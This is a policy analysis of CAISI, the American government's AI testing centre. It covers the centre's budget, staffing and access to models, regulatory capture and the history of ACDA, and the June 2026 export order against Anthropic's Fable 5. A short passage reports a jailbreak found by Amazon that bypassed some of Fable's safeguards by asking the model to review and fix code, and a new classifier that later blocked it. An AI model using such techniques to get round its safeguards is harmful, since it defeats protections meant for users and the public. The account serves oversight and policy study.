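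IFP estimated that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six "small" teams, which cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. At the end of September 2026, none of them was hiring. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan gave these teams 17 tasks.

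Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money, some $80 million a year, according to ABC News. AI Directory, a secondary site, reports that the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything in the Action Plan. That is close to the British institute's budget, but the figures aren't independent, because the think tank used the British institute's staffing as one of its guides. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to running the tests and following the field. A bare version of the centre would cost $26 million, roughly what the administration requested for 2027.

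Running tests costs more than an outsider might expect. A model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions it is given, so evaluators have to try many set-ups to find its best performance. Then they have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. Designing new tests will probably remain a cost too, because models improve so fast that hard tests soon become easy. IFP planned to move staff to other work once a set of tests was finished, on the assumption that the tests could run for many years before they needed major changes, which looks optimistic.

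Federal pay is a problem, though a smaller one than people often suppose. The ordinary federal scale topped out at about $195,000 in Washington in 2025, well below what frontier developers pay. NIST has its own performance-based pay system and can exceed that scale for a few senior scientists. CAISI also advertised technical posts under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants. In Britain, job adverts from 2025 offered the institute's most senior researchers up to about £145,000, around half of it as a technical allowance on top of a normal civil-service salary.

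Job security at the American centre is poor. CAISI's notice offered an appointment that could be extended to four years. New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless somebody certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". By Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, such terms discourage people from learning skills that are useful only in government, such as how to use intelligence reports in a test. The effect may be modest for engineers who never planned to stay beyond four years.

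Partnerships, like ACDA's contracts, can give the centre skills it lacks on a small budget. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first from the company's work with the centre. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* had earlier invited experts to join as guest researchers or through non-profit groups. But the government still needs someone who can tell a good benchmark from a bad one, especially because Scale also sells its services to AI developers.

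### Seeing unreleased models and secret information

How much an evaluator learns also depends on what the developer shares. The American and British bodies see unreleased models by agreement with developers. NIST describes the companies' cooperation as voluntary, and the AI Security Institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A developer can therefore decide how early to share a model, for how many days, and whether to include a version without its safeguards. In the delegation model, this means the company decides how much of the variance the tester can resolve.

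This gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developers, but calls its path delicate as calls for regulation grow. If ministers made it a regulator, it would probably need a legal right to see the models instead of relying on the companies' goodwill.

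The European Commission already has such a right. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. This is a much firmer basis for access than a memorandum. But the company's engineers know best how to get the most out of their model, and a fine can't easily make them help willingly.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so testers don't need permission to study them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government without agreements with developers could therefore study models close to the frontier, but it would get its warning several months after the first dangerous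 model appeared.

Some evaluations also require classified information. If a model describes how to build a nuclear weapon, only somebody cleared to see real designs can judge whether the description would work. ACDA had the same problem in 1961, when it depended on the Atomic Energy Commission for its weapons data. CAISSI requires its employees to be American citizens and works with the national security agencies, and IFP expected it to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the Energy and Homeland Security departments.

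A clearance doesn't bring access to the models either. IFP reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's power grids and water systems, still couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. CAISI had agreements with developers at the time but needed classified information from other agencies. The June executive order on classified cyber testing brought access to models and access to classified information closer together, but largely outside CAISI.

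| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About $80 million |
| Technical staff | Six small teams; the budget would cover roughly 28 to 43 people | More than 100 |
| Pay | NIST's own scale, with a few higher-paid senior posts | Civil-service salary plus a technical allowance |
| Hiring | Direct-hire authority, but no openings in September 2026 | Recruits from leading AI companies |
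| Unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Secret material | Through partner agencies | Through partner agencies |

### What a host department gives and takes

CAISI can draw on NIST's payroll, secure premises, own pay system and century of experience in measurement, all of which a new agency would have to build. NIST's leaders could also find money without waiting for Congress. IFP estimated that they have discretion over about 70 per cent of a $1.1 billion research account. Other agencies could pay the centre for evaluations or lend it staff, much as the armed forces lent officers to ACDA.

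But NIST has been shrinking. CyberScoop reported that it had lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office in 2025. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which also works on encryption and cybersecurity, had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. Congress gave NIST's laboratory programmes $844 million for 2026, and the administration asked for $729 million for 2027, according to the budget slides in NIST (2026). The same request would add $17 million for AI, including money to expand the centre.

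So the centre could grow while the other laboratories lose money. That makes sense if frontier AI is as dangerous as many people in government now think. But it means the centre competes for money with laboratories whose help it needs, and the director who settles their disputes has to keep all of them running. ACDA's director never had to compete with other laboratories for a share of a parent organisation's research account, but he had to defend his whole budget by himself, and in 1973 he lost nearly a third of it.

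Congress can fix some of these problems without moving the centre. It has let both the Securities and Exchange Commission, a standalone agency, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator inside the Treasury, pay above the ordinary federal scale. The House bill on CAISI, by contrast, capped the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it.

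## Capture by industry, by the host department and by political opponents

CAISI sees unreleased models only when their developers agree to share them, and most of the people who could test such models well work for those developers or used to. This dependence makes it easier for the industry to capture the centre and bend its work to suit the companies. The economist George Stigler thought such capture was normal in regulation.

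In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their regulation and that the rules work mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a few companies with large stakes organise more readily than a public whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $100 million each and would be worth $3 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company would willingly spend a few million dollars on lobbyists to stop the rule, while very few people would write to Congress over $3.

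Stigler also thought that companies often want regulation, because licences and technical requirements can keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recall in *The week that changed AI*. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so Anthropic might gain from the rules it supports. It might also believe in them, and its motive alone can't establish whether capture has occurred.

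### What would prove capture

Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many trucks on farms allowed heavier trucks, as did states where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. We would expect this pattern if farmers and railways shaped the rules. But farmers also vote, and a legislature that listened to its voters could have set similar limits.

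Daniel Carpenter and David Moss called for better evidence of capture in "Preventing Regulatory Capture" (2013), a volume they edited. They argued that anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, in terms others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it.

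The last step, showing that industry influence made the agency more lenient, is usually the hardest. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) discusses a gas pipeline explosion that killed seven people in California, after which critics questioned the diligence of the federal pipeline-safety agency. The industry might have captured the agency, but the agency might also have lacked legal powers, money or competent staff, or the country might have accepted occasional explosions because preventing them all would cost too much. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would have to know whether the agency would have been stricter without the industry's influence.

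This test separates capture from ordinary influence and honest agreement. A developer that points out a mistake in a government tester's benchmark has influenced the result, and the public is better off. A tester may also tell a company what it hoped to hear because the model is safe. Bagley adds that capture is a matter of degree, and that officials can contribute to it in good faith, for example by relying on company data they cannot check.

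Carpenter and Moss were writing about industry, but a host department or political opponents can also distort an agency's work. A host department controls an embedded unit's budget, promotions and publications, and can use that control to protect its own main mission. Political opponents can take over the agency's leadership. Voters are entitled to elect a President who wants a different policy, so the test for capture by opponents must also require that the new leaders keep the agency from doing a job that the law still gives it.

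People also make the opposite charge, that an agency has become an advocate for its own cause. Robert Lovett made an early version of it when he warned about "screwballs" at ACDA. Bagley considers the doggedness of single-mission agencies useful for some jobs, and he is right that somebody has to persist with unpopular findings. But officials will soon learn as little from a tester who always recommends delay as from one who never does.

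### Two agencies that the government broke up

The usual remedy for mission conflict is to split the organisation. The classic case is the Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law required it both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to license the industry's reactors. In 1961 the commission gave its licensing staff their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners, so the two jobs were partly separate well before Congress intervened.

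The licensing staff still relied on the commission's reactor developers for safety research. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, was more interested in breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they burn. He moved money to them from safety research on ordinary reactors. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model reactor core, contrary to the designers' expectations. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that several of the commission's own experts doubted its cooling rules.

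In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate research administration, which later became part of the Energy Department. The regulator kept many of its predecessor's staff and rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the regulator. In 2024, Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Within 50 years of the split, critics had accused the regulator both of promoting the industry and of restricting it too much.

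The Minerals Management Service, an agency in the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Within a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide these jobs among three bodies.

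The evidence that industry had captured the agency looked strong. Inspector general reports had described improper contacts between its employees and oil companies. In one Louisiana office, inspectors had accepted hunting trips and football tickets, and one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. Many people concluded that an agency that earned billions of dollars from drilling could not regulate it.

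Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist, doubted this explanation in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. The agency already kept royalty collection and offshore regulation in separate divisions that had little to do with each other. The most lurid scandal, involving sex, drugs and gifts, came from a royalty office near Denver that did not inspect rigs. Carrigan thought the agency's leniency mostly reflected what elected politicians wanted. Presidents and Congresses of both parties had pressed for more offshore oil, and President Obama proposed opening new waters three weeks before the explosion.

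In "Structured to Fail?" (2017), Carrigan compared federal agencies using performance ratings from the George W. Bush administration and found that regulators with other duties tended to score worse. But an agency can underperform for several reasons at once, and splitting it makes coordination harder. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight of the industry.

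The nuclear case is better evidence of mission conflict than the oil case, because the nuclear promoters decided which safety research to pay for, while the oil revenue collectors had no comparable control over the inspectors. A regulator's place on the organisation chart matters less than who controls its research, money and publications. Splitting an agency also does little when the President and Congress want lenient regulation, because they oversee the new agency too.

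### How opponents took over ACDA

ACDA had no industry to regulate, and its separate status gave it some protection from the State Department's main mission. Its opponents captured it through appointments instead. After the 1972 election the agency lost staff and money, and Nixon chose a sceptical director, Fred Iklé. Iklé's deputy, John Lehman, came from the National Security Council staff and had what Krepon calls "sharp elbows". The new leaders hired analysts who shared their doubts. Dismissals had already emptied a fifth of the posts, so they could change the balance of opinion inside the agency through hiring alone.

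Under Reagan the takeover went further. According to The Christian Science Monitor, ACDA's founders had meant it to be a counterweight to the Pentagon, but in the early 1980s it usually sided with Pentagon officials who opposed agreements. This fits the definition of capture rather well. ACDA's opposition probably did more damage than silence would have, because opponents of a treaty could point out that even the arms control agency was against it.

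The agency's defenders have to explain why, in those years, a unit inside the State Department did more for arms control than the standalone agency. Richard Burt, who ran the department's politico-military bureau, argued for compromises that ACDA resisted. Separation had made ACDA easier to take over in one respect, because a hostile President could control the whole agency by filling its top few posts, and nobody in another department had authority to correct it.

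Whether this was capture or democracy depends partly on one's view of arms control. Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's second director of the agency, thought the SALT II agreement had led the United States to slacken its defence effort while the Soviet Union pressed ahead with its own. Reagan had campaigned on similar views and won. Still, the 1961 Act gave the agency a duty to work towards arms control. A President who thought this a mistake could have asked Congress to change the law, but it was easier to appoint people who would do the job differently.

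### The AI testers' dependence on developers and on Commerce

Commerce's mission conflict over AI sharpened in July 2025, when Trump ordered the department to set up a programme promoting exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data systems to models and applications. If CAISI reported that a leading American model could help someone build a weapon, the report could discourage the foreign buyers the department is trying to attract.

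The conflict may already have affected which results the public saw. The centre published joint British and American tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI when it was the AI Safety Institute, but after it became CAISI it was best known for critical evaluations of Chinese models. A department that promotes American technology would naturally prefer reports that criticise Chinese models. The change also has an innocent explanation, since anyone can download and test most Chinese models, while American developers share unreleased models in confidence.

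Even the centre's supporters tend to defend it in commercial terms. In a June letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, Senator Ted Budd argued that its research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem", according to his office. That may be the best argument to use on this administration. But if competitiveness is the reason for keeping a testing body, officials will find it harder to defend a result that hurts an American company.

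AI developers also have leverage over the people who test their systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists the familiar routes to capture: lobbying, consultants who work for both sides, dependence on industry money, and staff who expect to work for the industry later. It adds one that is specific to AI. Evaluators need a lot of computing power, and three of the main American suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell AI products that an overseer would have to examine.

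The centre has also needed the industry's political support. By early March 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had an agreement to work with it, even though Musk's government cost-cutting team, DOGE, was threatening its future. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reports that the centre survived partly because the technology industry generally supported it, as did members of Congress. ABC News reports that OpenAI later urged policymakers to give it more money. Companies may well support the centre because they want credible tests, but its managers know that the industry's support helped it survive.

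Collin Burns's removal in April 2026 shows how a concern about capture can also serve a political purpose. Burns had recently worked for Anthropic, a company he would have to test, which was a reasonable cause for hesitation. A rule against such conflicts would also have covered OpenAI, his earlier employer. But the reported objection was to Anthropic, with which the administration was then in a dispute.

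### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a less restricted version that a small group of trusted organisations received for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that bypassed some of its safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

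The following afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationalities, it shut both models down for everybody that night.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also blamed Anthropic for not taking their request to fix the problem seriously, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several of that article's sources said the government had told the company that Fable would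 be the first test of the President's new executive order on AI security.

The security agencies had an older complaint, about who had access to Mythos. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access. The company then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic told them that the company had quickly cut off one telecoms firm when the government asked.

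Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. The source also said that on a 1 p.m. call on the day of the order, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without providing details of the threat.

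The company's account has better support on the technical question. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, though Anthropic had shown her the report. Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company ran these tests in its own defence, but the government published no evidence contradicting the result.

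The government's worry about who had access to Mythos is harder to dismiss. An official also told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. That would explain why only one company received an order, but not why the government issued it over the jailbreak or set a 90-minute deadline.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, CAISI's finding was a mild criticism of its own department's order. CAISI was not publishing its evaluations at the time, so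 the public had to rely on the company's account.

### Was anybody captured?

The order suggests that a department can promote an industry as a whole and still be very hard on one member of it. The usual fear is that this mission conflict will make the department too gentle, but Commerce stopped one of the country's most advanced AI exports. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the order a reversal.

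Stigler's theory is a reason to look at the companies that complained. Firms sometimes use a regulator against a competitor, and Anthropic's competitors gained when its best models were withdrawn. But Amazon had a lot to lose, with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models. Nobody has shown that any of the callers wanted the models withdrawn, so the charge of capture by industry fails Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires evidence of intent.

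Political hostility is a more plausible explanation, though also unproven. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks wrote that the export order was not connected to those disputes. The security concerns would have given officials a reason to act even against a company they liked, so hostility may have affected how quickly and severely they acted more than whether they acted at all.

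An outsider can't settle the matter, because the government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify an order. The accounts from both sides don't mention a CAISI assessment before the order. The accounts describe a warning from Amazon to Bessent and an order from Lutnick a day later. If CAISI had examined the jailbreak first and recorded a finding, Congress could at least have asked whether Lutnick followed it.

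The settlement made each side more dependent on the other. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access, assign staff to work alongside them and supply "a significant compute allocation". These promises would help a centre with so little money, but the centre would then rely on Anthropic for some of the means of testing it. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

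Lutnick's public statement combined the department's two roles. He said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Wilf-Townsend worries that such arrangements could lead to what the economist Luigi Zingales calls a "Medici vicious circle", in which companies turn market power into political power and then use that to gain more market power. The government used its discretion harshly against Anthropic in June, but it could later use the same discretion to favour Anthropic or a competitor.

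### Safeguards that can work inside a department

Lawyers used to treat removal protection as the main defence against capture. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) argued that this overlooked more practical features of an agency's design, such as its source of money, limits on where its staff may work, its relations with other agencies and with the states, and its ability to publish information. Barkow called these features "equalizing factors" because they offset the industry's advantage over the public. They matter more now that the Supreme Court has ended removal protection for most regulators.

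| Safeguard | In an embedded unit | CAISSI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected money | Possible, if Congress gives the unit its own budget line | Depends on NIST's budget |
| Limits on jobs and shareholdings | Works as well as in a standalone agency | Ordinary federal ethics rules |
| A formal say in other agencies' decisions | Weak, because the department's chief speaks for the unit | No guaranteed seat |
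| Enforcement by the states | Works wherever the federal body sits | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in January |
| Public reporting | Works only if the law limits the department's control | No current reports on particular models |

The FDA's experience suggests caution about funding an AI tester through industry fees. According to a 2022 estimate cited by the AI Now Institute, company fees paid for 65 per cent of the agency's work, though the FDA's own figure for its whole budget is nearer half. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years, and companies receive regular reports on whether it met its deadlines. Congress could avoid much of this by setting a levy on frontier developers in law and giving them no say in how the tester spends it.

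Guaranteed funding does not protect an agency from its own leaders. In *Designing Agency Independence*, Metzger (2011) saw the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as an unusual chance to test theories of agency design. One test came in 2025, when the bureau's acting director turned down some of its guaranteed funding.

Hiring limits transfer easily to an embedded unit. Federal law already bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and ethics rules generally keep new employees off cases involving a former employer for a year. For AI testers, the most important requirement is to sell shares and stock options, since a few years of equity in a frontier developer can be worth far more than a government salary. A long ban on returning to the industry would be riskier. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the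 companies, acknowledges that restricting moves between government and industry can leave an agency unable to hire good people, and CAISI offered its recruits appointments of at most four years. A ban that applied only to the developers whose models an employee had tested would deter fewer candidates.

An embedded unit does worst at exercising a formal say over other agencies. An independent tester could send its objection to Commerce and demand a written answer, whereas CAISSI would be objecting to its own superiors. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to obtain and record the centre's finding before restricting or clearing a model, which would have been useful in June. But the Secretary would still influence the careers of the people who wrote the finding.

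The states can make up for some of this because a federal department can't dismiss a state attorney general, but the federal government can try to override state law. Days after the Supreme Court's ruling on removal, the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement suggesting that its consumer protection law overrides some state AI laws, although the law does not expressly do so. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) describes this as an early sign of an independent commission adopting the President's agenda. The ruling may not be the main cause, since Trump had already removed the commission's Democrats in 2025. A statute that expressly preserved state enforcement would strengthen this safeguard.

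Public reporting probably offers the most protection against capture for the least reorganisation. It gives journalists, rival experts and foreign buyers information that a dispersed public would never collect. This partly answers Stigler's point about who organises. CAISI's reports stopped in June because officials above it could stop them. A law that set publication dates and let the centre's head release a summary without departmental clearance would take that power away. Publishing the standards for a halt in advance would also help. AEI, a free-market think tank, suggests rules that officials cannot change for a fixed period as a partial substitute for removal protection. For frontier AI the period would have to be short, perhaps a year, because the tests go out of date quickly.

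None of these measures helps much once an agency has been captured. For such cases, Bagley proposed a separate body within the executive branch that could investigate agencies for signs of capture and report on them, but not act. He thought existing inspectors general were independent and well informed, but that they concentrated on fraud and waste and seldom asked whether an industry had weakened an agency's work. Their independence looks less secure than it did in 2010, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. Congress would therefore do better to have CAISSI investigated by the Government Accountability Office, whose head the President cannot remove. Bagley did, however, expect that office to be reluctant to examine the pressure companies put on members of Congress.

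## The merger of the arms control agency into the State Department and what survived it

ACDA survived Nixon's cuts and Reagan's hostile appointees, but after the Cold War it had fewer supporters and a less obvious purpose. Two teams reviewed it in 1992, shortly before Bill Clinton took office. According to Tierney (1995), in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, the State Department's inspector general concluded that the agency had "lost ground to other agencies in recent years" and found no consensus among hundreds of experts on whether it should exist. The inspector general still recommended rebuilding it around technical work, such as dismantling the former Soviet nuclear arsenal.

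The other review, the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, reported that foreign governments were taking arms control matters elsewhere and that ACDA could no longer pay for much research. It also credited the agency with leading American work on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans producing or possessing chemical weapons, and doubted that the treaty would have been ready to sign without ACDA. Krepon, one of the review's three authors, recalls that they wanted to revive the agency and that an internal government assessment supported their view.

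The State Department wanted to absorb ACDA. Stephen Ledogar, then the American ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, told ADST about a study called "State 2000", which proposed dismantling ACDA and giving its parts to an under secretary of state. When the Clinton administration took up the question in 1993, Graham says, the Energy Department and the Secretary of Defense's office wanted a stronger, independent ACDA. The White House, the CIA and the office of the Joint Chiefs were neutral, and only State was opposed. The Pentagon had often fought ACDA, but it may have preferred a small agency to a more powerful State Department. Clinton kept ACDA and appointed John Holum to run it, but did little to strengthen Holum's position.

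### Helms, the veto and the chemical weapons treaty

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In March 1995 he proposed abolishing ACDA, the Agency for International Development and the US Information Agency. He considered ACDA a Cold War relic. The State Department had suggested a similar merger shortly before, but Vice President Al Gore rejected it.

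Senate Democrats held up Helms's bill for months. Congress then passed a compromise that would have required the President to abolish one of the three agencies and certify savings of $1.7 billion over four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*. Most people assumed he would choose ACDA. Clinton vetoed the bill in April 1996, and the House could not override the veto.

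In April 1997 President Clinton gave ACDA up. The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April, and the United States had to ratify it by then to help shape its inspection system from the start. Helms opposed the treaty and had kept it in his committee. In December 1996, by Graham's account, the White House told Holum that ACDA's "independent box" had to disappear. On 17 April 1997 Senate leaders agreed to schedule a debate on the treaty, and the next day the White House announced that ACDA would join the State Department. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

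Ledogar and Dean Rust, who had spent about 25 years at ACDA, both told ADST that the merger was one of the concessions made to secure the treaty, and the dates strongly support their account. Clinton's press secretary, Mike McCurry, told reporters that "we do not draw that linkage directly", in remarks republished by the Acronym Institute.

As a committee chairman, Helms could also disable the agency without passing a law. All four of ACDA's assistant directorships were vacant, and Holum wrote in *Looking Back*, a 2005 article, that Helms would have held up any nominations. Holum asked his senior advisers whether to negotiate or fight, and they all chose to negotiate.

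Congress then took 18 months to authorise the merger, for reasons that had little to do with arms control. The Senate passed its version by 90 votes to 5 in June 1997, but a dispute over abortion and foreign aid held up the bill. In October 1998 Congress added the merger to a large spending bill, which Clinton signed. ACDA closed on 1 April 1999. Some of its staff had T-shirts made showing an ocean liner marked "ACDA" sinking into a sea marked "State Department".

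### The arguments for and against abolition

John Tierney of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993 and objected to its basic purpose. He argued that arms control was one of several ways to protect the country, so the government should not fund an agency to promote it as the preferred one. In his view, Reagan's military build-up had brought the Soviet Union back to negotiations, and the treaties that followed left too little to negotiate to justify a separate agency. Other departments could do the remaining work, which was mostly carrying out existing agreements and stopping the spread of weapons.

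Tierney did not want one large State Department either. He would have given negotiations to State, treaty implementation to the Pentagon and nuclear testing issues to the Energy Department. He also proposed two bipartisan commissions, one on verification and compliance and one on nonproliferation, free of the "institutional biases and pressures" of executive agencies. He thus accepted much of the case for independence in judging whether another country is cheating.

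In 1989 his think tank, the Heritage Foundation, had proposed expanding ACDA by giving it State's arms control functions, to reduce the department's influence. The Cold War ended between the two proposals, which was a fair reason to change position. But control of ACDA had also passed from Republicans to Democrats by 1995, so partisanship may have played a part.

The administration argued that the merger would improve coordination. The State Department's *Reorganization Plan and Report* (1998) said it would combine ACDA's technical and negotiating skills with the department's knowledge of foreign countries. Supporters also expected it to remove duplicate press, legislative and administrative offices and to reduce the number of voices advising the President. ACDA's defenders saw fewer voices as the main drawback. The Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* predicted that the merger would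 narrow the options reaching the President. Other critics pointed out that the State Department already had too many layers and sent too many disputes to the Secretary, which made it a poor place to put more work.

Saving money turned out to be the weakest argument for the merger. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a congressional plan to merge the foreign affairs agencies could save $3 billion over five years. But Government Executive's *Less Reform Than Meets the Eye* (1999) reported that the administration promised only eventual efficiencies and no reduction in posts. ACDA was too small for its closure to save much.

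The coordination argument has better support, some of it from ACDA's own staff. Rust preferred an independent agency but found that the State Department's country specialists listened to him more once he was a colleague. Before the merger, he often had to persuade a State official to make his case for him. But his job narrowed after the merger; at ACDA he had been able to comment on almost any nuclear proliferation issue.

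### What ACDA's negotiators obtained

Holum's team could still ask Clinton to preserve the agency, which gave them some leverage, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright was sympathetic to them. They aimed to recreate the director's independence in a new post, the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security.

The hardest issue was whether a subordinate could take a disagreement with the Secretary to the President. Holum writes in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* (2013) that State's negotiators found the idea "shocking, if not laughable". On the drive to a White House meeting, he told Albright that agreeing to it would make the reorganisation a friendly merger instead of a hostile takeover. The two took opposite sides at the meeting. On the drive back, she said that had worked well and accepted the plan.

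ACDA's officials wanted the terms to outlast Clinton's presidency, so they pressed for a written presidential directive as well as his announcement. He issued one in June 1998. Other terms went into the reorganisation report the administration sent to Congress, and a few went into statute. Those few were harder to undo, because changing them would take an act of Congress, whereas a new President could replace the directive in a day.

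| Safeguard | Legal form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Seat at National Security Council meetings on arms control | Directive: the under secretary "shall be invited". The 1998 law only permitted attendance, subject to the President's direction | Fell out of use under George W. Bush |
| A voice separate from the Secretary's | Agreement with Albright, with general wording in the reorganisation report | Withered after 2001 |
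| Memoranda to the President, which the Secretary had to forward but could comment on | White House plan of April 1997, and implied by the title of senior adviser to the President | Virtually unusable against the Secretary by 2013 |
| State's leadership of the interagency groups on nonproliferation | Directive | Bush replaced the groups in February 2001 |
| Independent verification office | Reorganisation report, then a 1999 statute that made it a bureau | Grew in 2005, later merged with arms control |

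Even in Clinton's last weeks in office, the State Department's *Office of the Under Secretary of State* (2000) described the under secretary as attending Council meetings "at the direction of the President". Bush could therefore legally leave the under secretary out. His first national security directive abolished the old working groups and let his national security adviser choose the chairs of the new committees on arms control and proliferation.

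Graham thought that the reorganisation report was harder to change because it carried out the 1998 law, and that departing from it required new legislation. But the U.S. Code authorises the Secretary to "allocate or reallocate" any function the law transferred to the department. That power has limits, but it gave later Secretaries good grounds for rearranging the bureaus after notifying Congress, which is roughly what happened.

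Only the verification office had firm statutory protection. ACDA's team had failed to get a separate bureau for it in the negotiations, but Congress later insisted on one. The bureau also did best in the next reorganisation. That suggests statutes protect offices better than directives do, although conservatives in Congress also liked the bureau because its job was to catch other countries cheating.

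### The bureaus under Bush, Obama and Trump

The new structure operated for 20 months under Clinton before John Bolton became under secretary in 2001. Bolton, who distrusted formal arms control treaties, oversaw separate bureaus for arms control, nonproliferation, and verification and compliance.

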